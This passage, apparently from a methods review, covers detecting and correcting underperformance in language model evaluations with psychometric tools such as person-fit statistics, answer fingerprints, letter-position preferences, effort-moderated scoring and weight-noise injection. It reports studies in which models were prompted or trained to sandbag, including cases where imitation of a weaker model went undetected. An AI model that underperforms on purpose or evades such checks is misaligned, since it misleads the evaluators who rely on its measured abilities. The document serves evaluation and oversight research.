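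Armstrong and colleagues label the items in this narrow range as very easy, which looks like a sign error. The simulation used each test-taker's true ability, and at an ability of 1, so many failures on very easy items would have produced an extreme l_z. The results are much more consistent with very hard items, which a test-taker at that level would normally fail. An evaluator using l_z should therefore include easy items from the same domain, even if only the hard ones matter for the final decision.

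### An audit of models told to be cautious

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible on HarmBench and computed the person-fit statistic l_z on 196 items. They gave the instruction plainly, through a persona or with an incentive, and applied each version to the weakest category of harm, to items with a trigger phrase, or to every item.

The auditor knew the item parameters but had no earlier results from the model under test. To set the cutoff, the researchers computed l_z for 171 ordinary models and took the 10th percentile, −0.87. The 10th percentile of a standard normal distribution is −1.28, which would have flagged fewer than 10% of these models. The table shows how many runs the −0.87 cutoff flagged.

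| Where the instruction applied | Plain | Persona | Incentive | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Items with the trigger | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every item | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

In the last row, the pooled detection rate of 35% combines a rate of 19% for the plain and persona framings together, not far above the false-alarm rate, with a rate of 70% for the incentive framing. Perhaps the incentive changed some kinds of answers much more than others. But the counts are small, and even if all 31 runs were independent, the 95% interval for the pooled rate would run from about 19% to 55%.

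Reducing the test to 100 items barely changed the results for the plain framing. The cutoff flagged all 11 runs in which the instruction applied to one category, and 1 of the 11 in which it applied to every item.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for routine use. If 5% of the models an evaluator tests are selectively changing their behaviour and l_z detects 90% of them, then out of 1,000 models it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95. Only about a third of the flags would be correct.

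### Comparing a model with its earlier answers

When the instruction covered every item, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 logits and a maximum of 3.94. Selective instructions raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits. This is why comparing a model with its own earlier ability estimate works where l_z is weak. This comparison caught 84% of runs, including all the plain and persona runs that l_z had missed. Using both tests, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detected between 94% and 97% of runs, regardless of which items the instruction covered. The combined test must also produce at least as many false alarms as l_z alone.

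A third test, the response fingerprint, compares individual answers instead of ability. The researchers asked 16 model endpoints (the addresses providers use to serve their models) the same 500 questions again, and paired each endpoint with the reference model whose earlier answers most often matched its own. The test correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Two further catalogue entries could not be told apart, apparently because they served the same weights.

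Fingerprints can separate models that have the same ability. In 41 of 8,911 pairs of models, a 40-item ability test could not tell the two models apart on any of the eight benchmarks. The models in those pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items across all the benchmarks.

A model's answers also vary between runs, so the evaluator needs to know how much variation is normal. Repeated runs of the same endpoint differed on a median of 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, but 25% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The TruthfulQA scoring method was sensitive to small changes near its threshold. One endpoint's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2.0% expected from resampling. Its behaviour had clearly changed, but the fingerprint can't show whether the provider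 had replaced the model, changed its settings or added a prompt that made it underperform.

### Does the result carry over to hidden capability?

Extra caution raised the models' HarmBench scores, whereas under-elicitation lowers a score. This difference in direction doesn't affect l_z, because in the one-parameter model l_z stays the same if we swap right and wrong answers and reverse the signs of ability and difficulty. The models may still behave differently in the two cases. A model can refuse any request in much the same way, but to fail a task it has to produce a particular wrong answer, and it can fail tasks selectively.

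The selective runs may also have been unusually easy to detect. The instruction targeted each model's lowest-scoring category, which left the most room for improvement. A model that hid its skill in a subject where it was already weak would change fewer answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that they only prompted the models to underperform, and that models trained to do so might be harder to catch.

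Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* They trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate a weaker relative, Qwen3-1.7B, using a small set of added weights whose strength they could adjust. They then divided multiple-choice reasoning questions into thirds by difficulty and compared the two models on them at nearly equal accuracy.

| | Original model | Imitating model | Weaker model |
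|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 89% | 75% | 73% |
| Easy third | 98% | 78% | 83% |
| Middle third | 95% | 80% | 87% |
| Hard third | 62% | 41% | 15% |
| Correlation of success with difficulty | −0.52 | −0.35 | −0.60 |

The overall accuracies are higher than one would expect from the thirds because they include items whose difficulty the researchers could not estimate, and every model solved many of those items. Compared with the weaker model, the imitating model failed more easy items and solved far more hard ones. Removing correct answers at random would have given a correlation of −0.27, so the imitation only partly reproduced the weaker model's pattern. Gan and colleagues measured this correlation instead of l_z, but failing easy items while solving hard ones lowers l_z.

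The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the weaker model's own answers affected the difficulty estimates. Those estimates came from only twelve sets of answers, two of them from Qwen3-1.7B, so the items it failed tended to be rated harder. Two more sets came from the original model, but none came from the imitating model. Leaving Qwen3-1.7B and the original model out of the calibration would give a fairer comparison.

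The result also depended on the type of task. When the models had to call software tools with structured commands, the imitating model's mistakes and its pattern of success across difficulties closely matched the weaker model's, so a person-fit test would probably have missed this loss. The finding comes from a single model family, because a similar experiment with Llama models was inconclusive.

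### Favoured answer positions

On multiple-choice items, l_z uses only whether each answer was right and ignores which wrong option the model chose. That choice can reveal underperformance too. An evaluator can measure how evenly a model spreads its answers over k option letters with the normalised entropy,

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log k,

where pⱼ is the share of answers that go to letter j. H is 1 if the model uses all letters equally and 0 if it always gives the same one.

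In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on 2,000 ten-option questions. Only Llama-3-8B complied substantially. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, and the entropy of its answers across the ten options fell from 0.97 to 0.68. When told to underperform, it chose option E 51% of the time and F or G another 29%. In an earlier pilot, *Below-Chance Blindness*, the same model's entropy had fallen from 0.98 to 0.79.

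Cacioli rotated the options within each question in case option E had contained more tempting wrong answers. After the rotation, the model still chose E 50% of the time. It was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4% of the time when it was at A. This is strong evidence that the model was mostly choosing by position.

That idea nevertheless failed its preregistered test, which required the model to choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions. The model did so on only 37%. Its overall preference for E, F and G was stable, but the questions on which it chose each letter changed. Cacioli therefore recommends testing the distribution of letters instead of individual questions.

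The models that Gan and colleagues trained had a similar preference. When its accuracy matched the weaker model's, the imitating model answered D 46% of the time. The weaker model, a Qwen model, used the letters about equally, with none above 28%, so the imitating model had not copied the preference from it. When the researchers strengthened the imitation further, the share of D answers rose to 74% at an accuracy of 50%, and eventually to more than 90%. Two Llama models favoured A instead.

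More capable models may underperform without favouring an answer position. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner, its accuracy fell from 97% to 32%, with its answers spread fairly evenly over the four letters. Claude Opus 5 scored 1.2% when asked for 20% of its normal performance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 1.2% when asked for 30%. A model that ignores the questions should score at least 23.7% on average, which is the share of the rarest letter in the answer key. Claude and Gemini scored far below that, so they must have recognised correct answers and avoided them.

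By contrast, none of the three small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* scored significantly below chance in any of the four subjects when told to underperform. Two of them did when told to pick the least likely option, with accuracy as low as 2.4%. These two could avoid correct answers, but they did not treat a general request to underperform as an instruction to do so.

A favoured position does not prove sandbagging either. On the task about who was telling the truth, BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma had results consistent with always giving the same answer, although nobody had told them to underperform. An evaluator should first measure the model's letter preferences under ordinary prompts, preferably with the options in random order.

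### Interpreting a flag

Ordinary models can fit badly for many reasons. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, tested 71 models on medical questions and compared their success rates across levels of difficulty. Eleven of the 15 weakest models did worse as items became harder. Mistral-7B, for example, fell from 73% on the easiest items to 3% on the hardest. The other four did not follow this pattern. One, a version of CodeLlama trained for a programming language, solved 9.6% of easy items and 13.7% of medium ones.

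Luo and colleagues suggest that such models respond to the surface form of a question, but leave the cause open. For CodeLlama, a formatting problem seems more likely. The prompt required a single letter, and the scoring program marked any other form of answer wrong. Guessing would usually score above 9.6% on multiple-choice questions, so the model probably often gave answers the program didn't accept. If so, the misfit reflects an elicitation loss, but not a deliberate one. An evaluator could check this in minutes by reading some raw answers.

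Strong models can have irregular answer patterns too. OpenAI's codex-mini solved 88.5% of the easiest items but 98.1% of the next-easiest group. It may lack some basic knowledge or have misread a few questions, or some answer keys may be wrong. Sinharay advises against treating a person-fit flag on a human test as evidence of fraud without other information, such as seating charts or interviews. Transcripts and repeated tests under another prompt can provide such information for language models.

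When the evaluator suspects a particular set of items, a test of those items is usually more powerful than l_z. The simplest such test compares the ability estimated from the suspected items with the ability estimated from the rest. Suppose the 100 items in the earlier example are 50 biology questions and 50 others, with the same mix of difficulties in each half, and that all 20 losses are refusals of biology questions. If these refusals are spread over the difficulties as in the second row of the table, l_z is −2.5. The model solves 10 of the biology questions and 30 of the others, which gives ability estimates of −1.93 and 0.59. The difference is 2.52 logits, or 4.8 times its standard error of 0.53.

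The evaluator should choose the suspected items before looking at the answers, since a model will always do unusually badly on some set of items by chance. Even then, the comparison shows only that the model did worse on biology. The questions may under-elicit its performance, or it may know little biology. The evaluator would need to ask the questions under another condition to tell which.

A good fit is only weak evidence that the test elicited a model's full ability. If a model reproduces a weaker model's answers exactly, it will have the same l_z, which may be normal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly notes that the failures of models trained to imitate weaker ones look natural because they copy real mistakes. The multiple-choice experiment by Gan and colleagues suggests that imitation often leaves traces in practice, but their tool-use results suggest that it doesn't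 always.

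## Correcting the ability estimate for affected items

Once an evaluator has identified the items that under-elicit a model's performance, they can correct the estimate of the model's ability in several ways. These methods differ mainly in what they assume about the answers to the affected items.

Suppose a test has 20 items, each with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. A model has a true ability of 1, but it loses 2 logits on ten of them. It has a 73% chance of solving each sound item and a 27% chance of solving each affected one, so its expected score is 7.31 + 2.69 = 10. An evaluator who ignores the loss will estimate its ability at 0, with a standard error of 0.45. The 95% interval runs from −0.88 to 0.88, which excludes the true ability of 1.

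The table shows what each correction does with these expected answers.

| Correction | Main assumption | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No item is affected | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Drop the ten affected items | The other ten are sound and measure the same ability | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Estimate a loss for this model alone | As above | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Estimate one loss for ten similar models | All ten models lose the same amount | 1.00 | 0.53 |
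| Add a second dimension for the loss | Losses vary between models around a known average of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Down-weight improbable answers | Affected answers look improbable | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Cap the chance of success at 0.68 | The evaluator knows the cap | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Treat answers to the affected items as disengaged | Those answers contain no information about ability | 1.00 | 0.71 |

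### Dropping the items or estimating their loss

Dropping the affected items removes the bias but also half of the data. The new 95% interval runs from −0.40 to 2.40, so it still includes the uncorrected estimate of 0. The evaluator would need about 25 sound items to get the standard error back to 0.45.

Dropping items can also change what the test measures. If the ten affected items are the only ones on biology, the corrected estimate no longer covers biology.

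The evaluator has to drop all answers to the affected items, both correct and wrong. Removing only the wrong ones would leave 10 correct answers out of 12.69, which gives an ability estimate of 1.31.

Failing to drop an affected item does more harm than dropping a sound one. If the evaluator finds only seven of the ten affected items, the estimate is 0.51, which reflects about half of the correction needed. If the evaluator drops all ten affected items and three sound ones by mistake, the standard error rises to 0.85, but this causes no bias as long as the choice of items doesn't depend on the model's answers.

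Instead of dropping the items, the evaluator could keep them and estimate the loss γ along with the ability. The log-likelihood then has two parts,

ℓ(θ, γ) = ℓ_sound(θ) + ℓ_affected(θ − γ).

The affected answers fit best when θ − γ = −1. For any θ, some value of γ satisfies this, so the second part has the same maximum for every θ. The ability estimate therefore depends only on the sound items, and both the estimate and its standard error are the same as if the evaluator had dropped the affected items. Keeping the affected items adds only an estimate of the loss, γ, which is 2 with a standard error of 1.01.

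The affected items become useful again if several models share the same loss, because the other models' answers help to estimate it. This is the idea behind giving items a separate difficulty for each group. If M models of similar ability have the same loss, the variance of each ability estimate is

Var(θ̂) = 1/(I_s + I_a) + [I_a/(I_s + I_a)]² Var(γ̂),

where I_s and I_a are the Fisher information from the sound and the affected items. Both are 1.97 here, and Var(γ̂) is 1.02/M, so the variance is 0.254 + 0.254/M. The standard error falls from 0.71 for one model to 0.55 for five and 0.53 for ten. It can't fall below 0.50, the value when the loss is known exactly.

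Using the same loss for every model causes errors when models lose different amounts. If the evaluator assumes a loss of 2, a model of ability 1 that loses 3 gets an estimate of 0.62. A model of the same ability that loses nothing gets 2.24, because the correction compensates for a loss that didn't occur.

The analyst can group test-takers by known characteristics, such as the developer, or infer the groups from the answers. *A Two-Step Estimation Approach of Latent Class-Item Response Theory Models* combines the two methods. Known characteristics can help predict which hidden class a test-taker belongs to, and can also directly change the chance of success on an item.

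A compromise is to let each model have its own loss but assume that losses vary around a common average. Each model then has two unobserved quantities, its ability and its loss, which is why psychometricians call the loss a second dimension. The standard error of ability is 0.55 logits if losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and 0.62 if they have a standard deviation of 1. The more the losses vary, the closer the result comes to that of dropping the affected items.

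### Down-weighting answers and capping success

The methods described so far require the evaluator to know which items are affected. Robust estimators are meant to avoid this requirement by giving less weight to answers that are improbable at the estimated ability. In the twenty-item example they don't change the estimate, because at an estimated ability of 0 every answer, right or wrong, has a probability of 50%.

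Even when difficulties vary, down-weighting can make the estimate worse. In the earlier 100-item example, the model's estimate should have been 0.59, but failing the 20 easiest items it could solve lowered it to −0.59. A model with that lower ability has a 7% chance of solving one of the hardest items and a 20% chance of failing one of the easiest, so the model's genuine successes look more suspicious than its false failures. If the evaluator repeatedly removes every answer with a probability below 10% and re-estimates, the estimate falls further, to −0.82. With a cutoff of 20%, it rises to 0.28, but the evaluator can't tell from the answers which cutoff is right.

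Removing only improbable failures can inflate the ability estimate, because every model fails some easy items by chance. An evaluator could choose this rule because under-elicitation lowers scores, but with a 20% cutoff it would raise the estimate for an unaffected model of ability 0 by about 0.1.

Another option is to put an upper limit d on the probability of success,

P = dσ(a(θ − b)).

An upper limit d on the probability of a correct answer describes a model that fails a fixed share of items regardless of how easy they are, for example because it sometimes produces an invalid answer. In the twenty-item example, the expected score of 10 requires dσ(θ) = 0.5. The ability estimate θ is then 0.51 if d is 0.8, 1 if d is 0.68, and 1.61 if d is 0.6. All three fit the total score equally well, so the evaluator needs another way to determine d.

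Easy items can help estimate the upper limit on a model's success rate. If the rate levels off at 80% as items get easier, a limit near 80% is plausible. This works only if the model fails easy and hard items equally often for reasons other than lack of ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a careless-error parameter didn't improve the fit, but they used one limit per item for all models. A separate limit for each model would be more relevant to under-elicitation.

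### Effort-moderated scoring

Human test-takers under-elicit themselves when they don't try. In tests without personal consequences, some people answer too quickly to have read the question, which psychometricians call rapid guessing. Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, introduced the effort-moderated model to deal with this. It uses response times to decide which answers to trust:

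P = F[c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))] + (1 − F)(1/h).

F is 1 if the test-taker spent at least a threshold time on the item and 0 otherwise. If F is 1, the answer follows the ordinary item response model, where c is the usual allowance for guessing. Otherwise, the answer is correct with probability 1/h, where h is the number of answer options, regardless of the test-taker's ability.

Because 1/h doesn't depend on θ, a fast answer multiplies the likelihood by the same constant at every ability and doesn't move the maximum. Effort-moderated scoring is therefore equivalent to deleting the fast answers, as *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) explains. It deletes individual answers instead of whole items, so an item that one person guessed on can still count for everyone else.

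Wise and DeMars found that, on real and simulated data, the effort-moderated model fitted better than the standard three-parameter model, recovered item parameters more accurately, and produced ability estimates that agreed better with other measures. *Modeling student test-taking motivation in the context of an adaptive achievement test* (2016) found that, of the models it examined, only the effort-moderated model was consistent with real students' rapid guessing.

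Liu and colleagues simulated 2,000 people taking a 60-item multiple-choice test and varied how many of them guessed and how often. The table shows the average underestimate of ability, in standard deviations. Negative values are overestimates.

| Simulated guessing | Share of all answers | Standard model | Effort-moderated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people guess on a tenth of items | 1% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
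| 10% of people guess on half of items | 5% | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| 25% of people guess on half of items | 12.5% | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| 50% of people guess on half of items | 25% | 1.74 | −0.02 |

The standard model's errors seem too large. If someone of average ability guesses on half of such a test, their ability estimate should be about 1.5 standard deviations too low. If half the sample does this, the average error should be closer to 0.8 than the reported 1.74. An earlier simulation that Liu and colleagues cite also found smaller errors, around 0.20 standard deviations when 6.25% to 12.5% of answers were guesses. The conclusion that effort-moderated scoring removes most of the bias is still reasonable, but the method had an advantage in Liu and colleagues' simulation because the guessed answers were identified exactly.

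The benefit was smaller on real data. Liu and colleagues analysed two reasoning tests taken by 1,619 people and flagged 4.8% of the answers on one and 0.3% on the other. Ability estimates from the two tests correlated at 0.272 under the standard model and 0.305 under the effort-moderated model.

### When disengagement depends on ability

*Treating Noneffortful Responses as Missing* (2025) shows that effort-moderated scoring, which deletes guessed answers, requires those answers to be "missing at random". The chance of guessing may vary with things the analyst has observed and taken into account, such as the other answers, but once these are known, it must not also depend on what the missing answer would have been.

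In the twenty-item example, the model solves 2.69 of the ten affected items, although it could solve 7.31. Two very different behaviours could produce this result.

The model might refuse 63% of the affected items, regardless of whether it can solve them. That is 6.32 refusals, leaving 13.68 answers, of which 10 are correct. Deleting the refusals gives the right ability, 1, with a standard error of 0.61. This is more precise than dropping all ten affected items, because the ones the model attempted are still informative.

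The model might instead attempt every item and deliberately fail 4.62 of those it could solve. If the evaluator correctly identifies every deliberate failure from the model's reasoning and deletes those items, 10 correct answers out of 15.38 remain, and the ability estimate is only 0.62. The remaining answers are unrepresentative because the deletion removes only items the model could solve and keeps all its genuine failures. The right correction in this case is to count each deliberate failure as a success, which gives an ability of 1.

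An evaluator therefore needs to know why the model failed as well as which answers are affected. Counting a deliberate failure as a success is reasonable if the reasoning shows that the model found the correct answer before giving a wrong one. If the model decided to fail before working on the problem, nobody knows whether it could have solved the problem, and deleting the item may be better.

When low effort is related to ability, Liu and colleagues add a second dimension to the statistical model. Each test-taker has an ability θ and a tendency to make an effort ξ. The probability that test-taker i makes an effort on item j is

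P(Fᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(ξᵢ − eⱼ),

where eⱼ describes how strongly the item discourages effort. The analyst deletes the low-effort answers as before, but also estimates the correlation between θ and ξ. If less able people guess more often, the frequency of a person's guessing becomes evidence about their ability.

In a second simulation by Liu and colleagues, effort-moderated scoring and the method with the second dimension both had a typical error of 0.49 standard deviations in estimated ability when effort and ability were unrelated. When effort and ability correlated at 0.8, the error fell to 0.43 with the second dimension but stayed at 0.49 with effort-moderated scoring.

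This gain depends on the correlation being the same for everyone, which is a risky assumption for language models. Suppose abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and effort and ability correlate at 0.8 across the calibrating models. The model in the example solves 7.31 of its ten sound items but refuses so often that its effort is 1.5 standard deviations below average. Its predicted ability based on effort alone is −1.2. Combining that prediction with the answers to the ten sound items gives an estimate of −0.2, compared with 0.68 if effort and ability were unrelated. Even the second figure is below 1, because the calculation pulls every estimate towards the population average. A capable model with strict safety training could therefore receive a lower ability estimate because it refuses.

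Sideridis and Alahmadi (2022), in *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding*, relax a different assumption by letting the probability that a fast answer is correct depend on ability, because an able person may rule out some wrong options at a glance. They set this probability to kθ + g, where g is the chance level and k is a small positive slope. The idea applies to language models too, since a poorly elicited answer can still reflect some ability, as it does in the twenty-item example. But the formula doesn't always give a valid probability. With g = 0.25 and k = 0.228, a slope they cite from earlier work, the result is negative for any ability below about −1.1.

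Their software also assigns an ability of −1.10 to anyone judged to be guessing throughout, which is just the logit of a 25% chance of success. In one example, this replaced an estimate of 1.02 for someone who had solved five of seven items. If none of a test-taker's answers reflects effort, the test provides no estimate of ability, and reporting a low one would repeat the mistake the correction is meant to fix.

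### A comparison of treatments for rapid guessing

Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026), in *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing*, tested whether analysts need to identify individual guesses or only the test-takers who make little effort. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people taking a 20-item test and estimated the difference in average ability between the groups in four ways: ignoring rapid guessing, adding an indicator for people who guessed on at least 10% of items, deleting the individual guesses, and combining the indicator with deletion.

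The treatments differed most when 15% of all answers were guesses, the true difference between the groups was 1 standard deviation, and the higher-ability group guessed more. The table shows the error in the estimated difference under these conditions, for two ways of setting the time threshold.

| Treatment | Fixed threshold of 5 seconds | Separate threshold for each item |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore guessing | −0.154 | −0.154 |
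| Indicator for each person | −0.149 | −0.148 |
| Delete individual guesses | −0.027 | 0.029 |
| Both | −0.034 | 0.019 |

The indicator for each person barely helped, because the guessed answers still counted as evidence of ability. The equivalent for language models would be to record that a model often refuses and adjust for this in the analysis, while still scoring its refusals as wrong. On the evidence of this simulation, an evaluator should handle refusals answer by answer instead.

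The simulation favoured deletion because its guesses were correct at exactly the chance rate and were mostly much faster than real attempts. In real data from 478 current and former German university students, 32% to 34% of the flagged answers were correct, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so some were probably honest attempts or informed guesses. All the corrections slightly reduced the estimated difference between two groups of students, from 0.66 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.90) to as little as 0.59.

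No time threshold separates guesses from attempts perfectly, because some people guess slowly and others solve items quickly. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which several threshold methods misclassified between 8.0% and 16.4% of answers. In the paper's own simulations, the methods tended to leave guesses unflagged rather than flag real attempts. This is the more harmful of the two errors for the ability estimate, as the example with seven of ten affected items shows.

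Mixture models avoid a fixed threshold by calculating the probability that each answer was a guess. Zhang, Zhang and Lu (2022), in *Bayesian Analysis of Aberrant Response and Response Time Data*, use both the answer and the time it took. If a person guesses on a share π of items, the probability that a wrong answer was a guess is

π(1 − g)h(t) / [π(1 − g)h(t) + (1 − π)(1 − P)f(t)],

where g is the chance that a guess is correct, P is the chance that a real attempt is correct, and h(t) and f(t) describe how probable the response time t is for a guess and for an attempt. For a correct answer, g replaces 1 − g and P replaces 1 − P.

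If a person guesses on 10% of items, with g = 0.25 and P = 0.73, then without response times a wrong answer has a 24% probability of being a guess, and a correct one has a 4% probability. If the response time is 20 times more probable for a guess than for an attempt, these figures rise to 86% and 43%. Most of the evidence comes from the response time, so the method needs an equally informative signal to work on language models.

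### What could replace response time

A language model's response time is a poor substitute for a human's, because it also depends on hardware and server load. However, a program can often detect some elicitation failures from the output, such as refusals, answers in an invalid format, and answers cut off at the token limit. These signals apply to individual answers, as effort-moderated scoring requires, and usually show the cause of the failure.

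It is harder to find a signal for a model that attempts a problem half-heartedly or fails it on purpose. One candidate is the length of its reasoning. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, combine accuracy and reasoning length in one statistical model. For language model i and item j, with Rᵢⱼ = 1 for a correct answer and Tᵢⱼ for the number of reasoning tokens, it assumes

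P(Rᵢⱼ = 1) = Φ(aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ),

log Tᵢⱼ ~ N(ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ, λⱼ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve. A higher b means an easier item here. The model's speed is τ, so a high τ means short reasoning. ω is the item's typical log length after accounting for φ and τ, φ measures how strongly the item's length depends on speed, and λ is the remaining variance. Ability and speed follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ.

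The correlation makes length useful for estimating ability. Xu and colleagues show that the precision of the ability estimate is 1/(1 − ρ²) plus the Fisher information from the answers. With ρ = −0.8, the value in their simulations, the first term is 2.78, compared with 1 if there were no correlation. For the ten sound items in the example, this would reduce the standard error from 0.58 to 0.46, if abilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit and the test is long enough to measure the model's speed accurately.

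Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open-weight models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with and without a worked example in the prompt. They treated each combination of model and prompt as a separate test-taker and had 138 after removing those that solved no problems. More capable models wrote longer reasoning on all four sets, and the relationship was stronger on harder problems. On three of the sets combined, the joint model predicted unseen answers with an average error of 0.183, versus 0.269 for a model that used accuracy alone.

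Length also changed some rankings. One version of Qwen3-30B solved 15 of the 30 AIME25 problems with an average of 5,168 reasoning tokens, and another solved 14 with an average of 5,922. The joint model ranked the second version higher. That ranking may better predict how the two would do on other problems, but a developer could exploit the joint model by training a language model to write more.

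The joint model doesn't correct for low effort and can make the problem worse, because it treats short reasoning as evidence of low ability. Effort-moderated scoring instead treats a suspiciously fast answer as uninformative. If a capable language model fails because its settings limit it to brief reasoning, the joint model lowers its ability estimate twice, once for the wrong answers and again for the short reasoning. This is the same error as lowering a capable model's estimate because it refuses to answer.

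There are further reasons to doubt length as a sign of effort. Xu and colleagues found a correlation between models, which doesn't show that a particular model tries less hard when it writes less. They caution that some models reason at length on hard problems and still get them wrong, which may violate the assumption that one correlation fits all models. They counted tokens with each model's own tokenizer, so the same text can have different lengths for different models. They also capped reasoning at 10,240 tokens, so a model that reaches the cap before answering has a long reasoning text and a wrong answer, even though the cap may have caused the failure. A model that underperforms on purpose might also write a lot while working out a convincing mistake.

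In human tests, low-effort answers can distort a joint model considerably. In *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing*, Deribo, Goldhammer and Kroehne (2022) analysed a computer skills test that German students took either under supervision or alone online. The way they treated rapid guesses strongly affected their conclusions about how speed relates to ability and how much precision response times add. An evaluator of language models should therefore remove refusals and cut-off answers before estimating how answer length relates to ability.

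Length is probably more useful for comparing a model with itself. If a model usually writes 3,000 tokens on an item under one prompt but 200 under another, the second prompt may be reducing its effort. Deribo and colleagues flagged answers that took less than 10% of the average time for the item, and an evaluator could try a similar rule for tokens. The evaluator would need to test the threshold on models whose performance loss is known, because a short answer can also mean that the item was easy for the model.

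### Corrections designed for language models

A full correction for under-elicitation would use a model's answers in a poor condition to estimate its ability in a better one. Some existing methods for language models do part of this. Jo and Wilson average over rewordings, which corrects only for shifts that cancel out. The latent-space study adjusted scores for the effect of answer labels, but this made rankings agree less with those from another scoring method. The joint model of accuracy and length makes ability estimates more precise, but only for the condition in which the models were tested.

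Evaluators could apply the methods from human testing to refusals and invalid answers with little change, because identifying these responses doesn't require a time threshold. These methods are much less suitable for deliberate failures that look like honest mistakes, because both the flags and the reason for failure are uncertain.

Evaluators can also ask a language model the same question again without it remembering the first attempt, which is rarely possible in human testing. If the evaluator in the twenty-item example can repeat the ten affected items in a condition that causes no loss, all 20 answers become usable. The ability estimate is then 1 with a standard error of 0.50. This is as precise as the estimate would be if the loss were known exactly, and it requires no assumption about how the loss varies between models.

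## Recovering lost performance by altering a model's internal state

Evaluators may not be able to find better conditions for retesting a model, and a model that underperforms on purpose may do so under every prompt they try. If they have the model's weights, they can instead alter its internal state and see whether its score rises. When the change contains no information about the answers, a clearly higher score is strong evidence that the model had ability the original test missed.

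### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The model computes these numbers, called activations, anew for each input. Its weights, the parameters it learned in training, stay the same across inputs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual stream has 3,584 numbers at each position and passes through 28 layers.

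Such a list is a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions, and some directions in it correspond to properties of the model's behaviour. To find a direction for underperformance, researchers run the same questions under an honest and an underperforming condition, then subtract one condition's average activation from the other's. If v is this difference scaled to length 1 and h is an activation, then h·v is the activation's coordinate along the direction.

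Steering changes the activations while the model runs, most simply by adding a multiple of a vector v to the activation vector h. Fine-tuning changes the weights. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the activations without changing the model and predicts, for example, whether an answer is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, report that activations contain information about truthfulness that can help detect a model's errors. A probe gives evidence of what a model represents, but it does not produce better answers for the evaluator to score, as successful steering or fine-tuning does.

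### Adding noise to the weights

The crudest intervention is random damage. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that noise should lower an honest model's score, but might disrupt deliberate underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability. They added random numbers to the weights at up to 100 increasing strengths, tested the model at each, and repeated the whole sweep with five sets of random draws. The result is the improvement ratio,

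φ = m / b,

where b is the accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy of any noisy version. The table shows some of the results. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Model and benchmark | Cause of underperformance | φ, ordinary condition | φ, underperforming condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
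| Phi-3-medium, ARC | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Incentive in the prompt | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Across all models and benchmarks, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 in the ordinary condition and between 1.18 and 10.29 in the underperforming one. A small decision-tree classifier given only φ distinguished the two conditions with 96.2% accuracy on models it had not been trained on, compared with 86.7% for a linear classifier. With one set of random draws instead of five, the tree's accuracy fell to 84.6%. Half of the test cases were underperforming models, which is probably a much higher share than evaluators would encounter in practice.

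The ratio is a poor measure of how much ability the noise recovered, because it depends heavily on the starting score. A rise from 5% to 50% gives a ratio of 10, and a rise from 50% to 95% gives 1.9, although both are gains of 2.94 logits. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 is possible only because its accuracy without noise was below 10%.

### Why the best of many runs is biased upward

Taking the best of many noisy runs also inflates the ratio for models with no hidden ability. Suppose such a model solves 50 of 100 questions, and noise affects only 10 borderline questions, each of which a noisy version solves half the time. The noisy versions still solve 50 questions on average, but the best of five would solve about 51.8 and the best of 500 about 54.4, a ratio of 1.09 without any real gain. That ratio is within the range that Tice and colleagues found in the ordinary condition.

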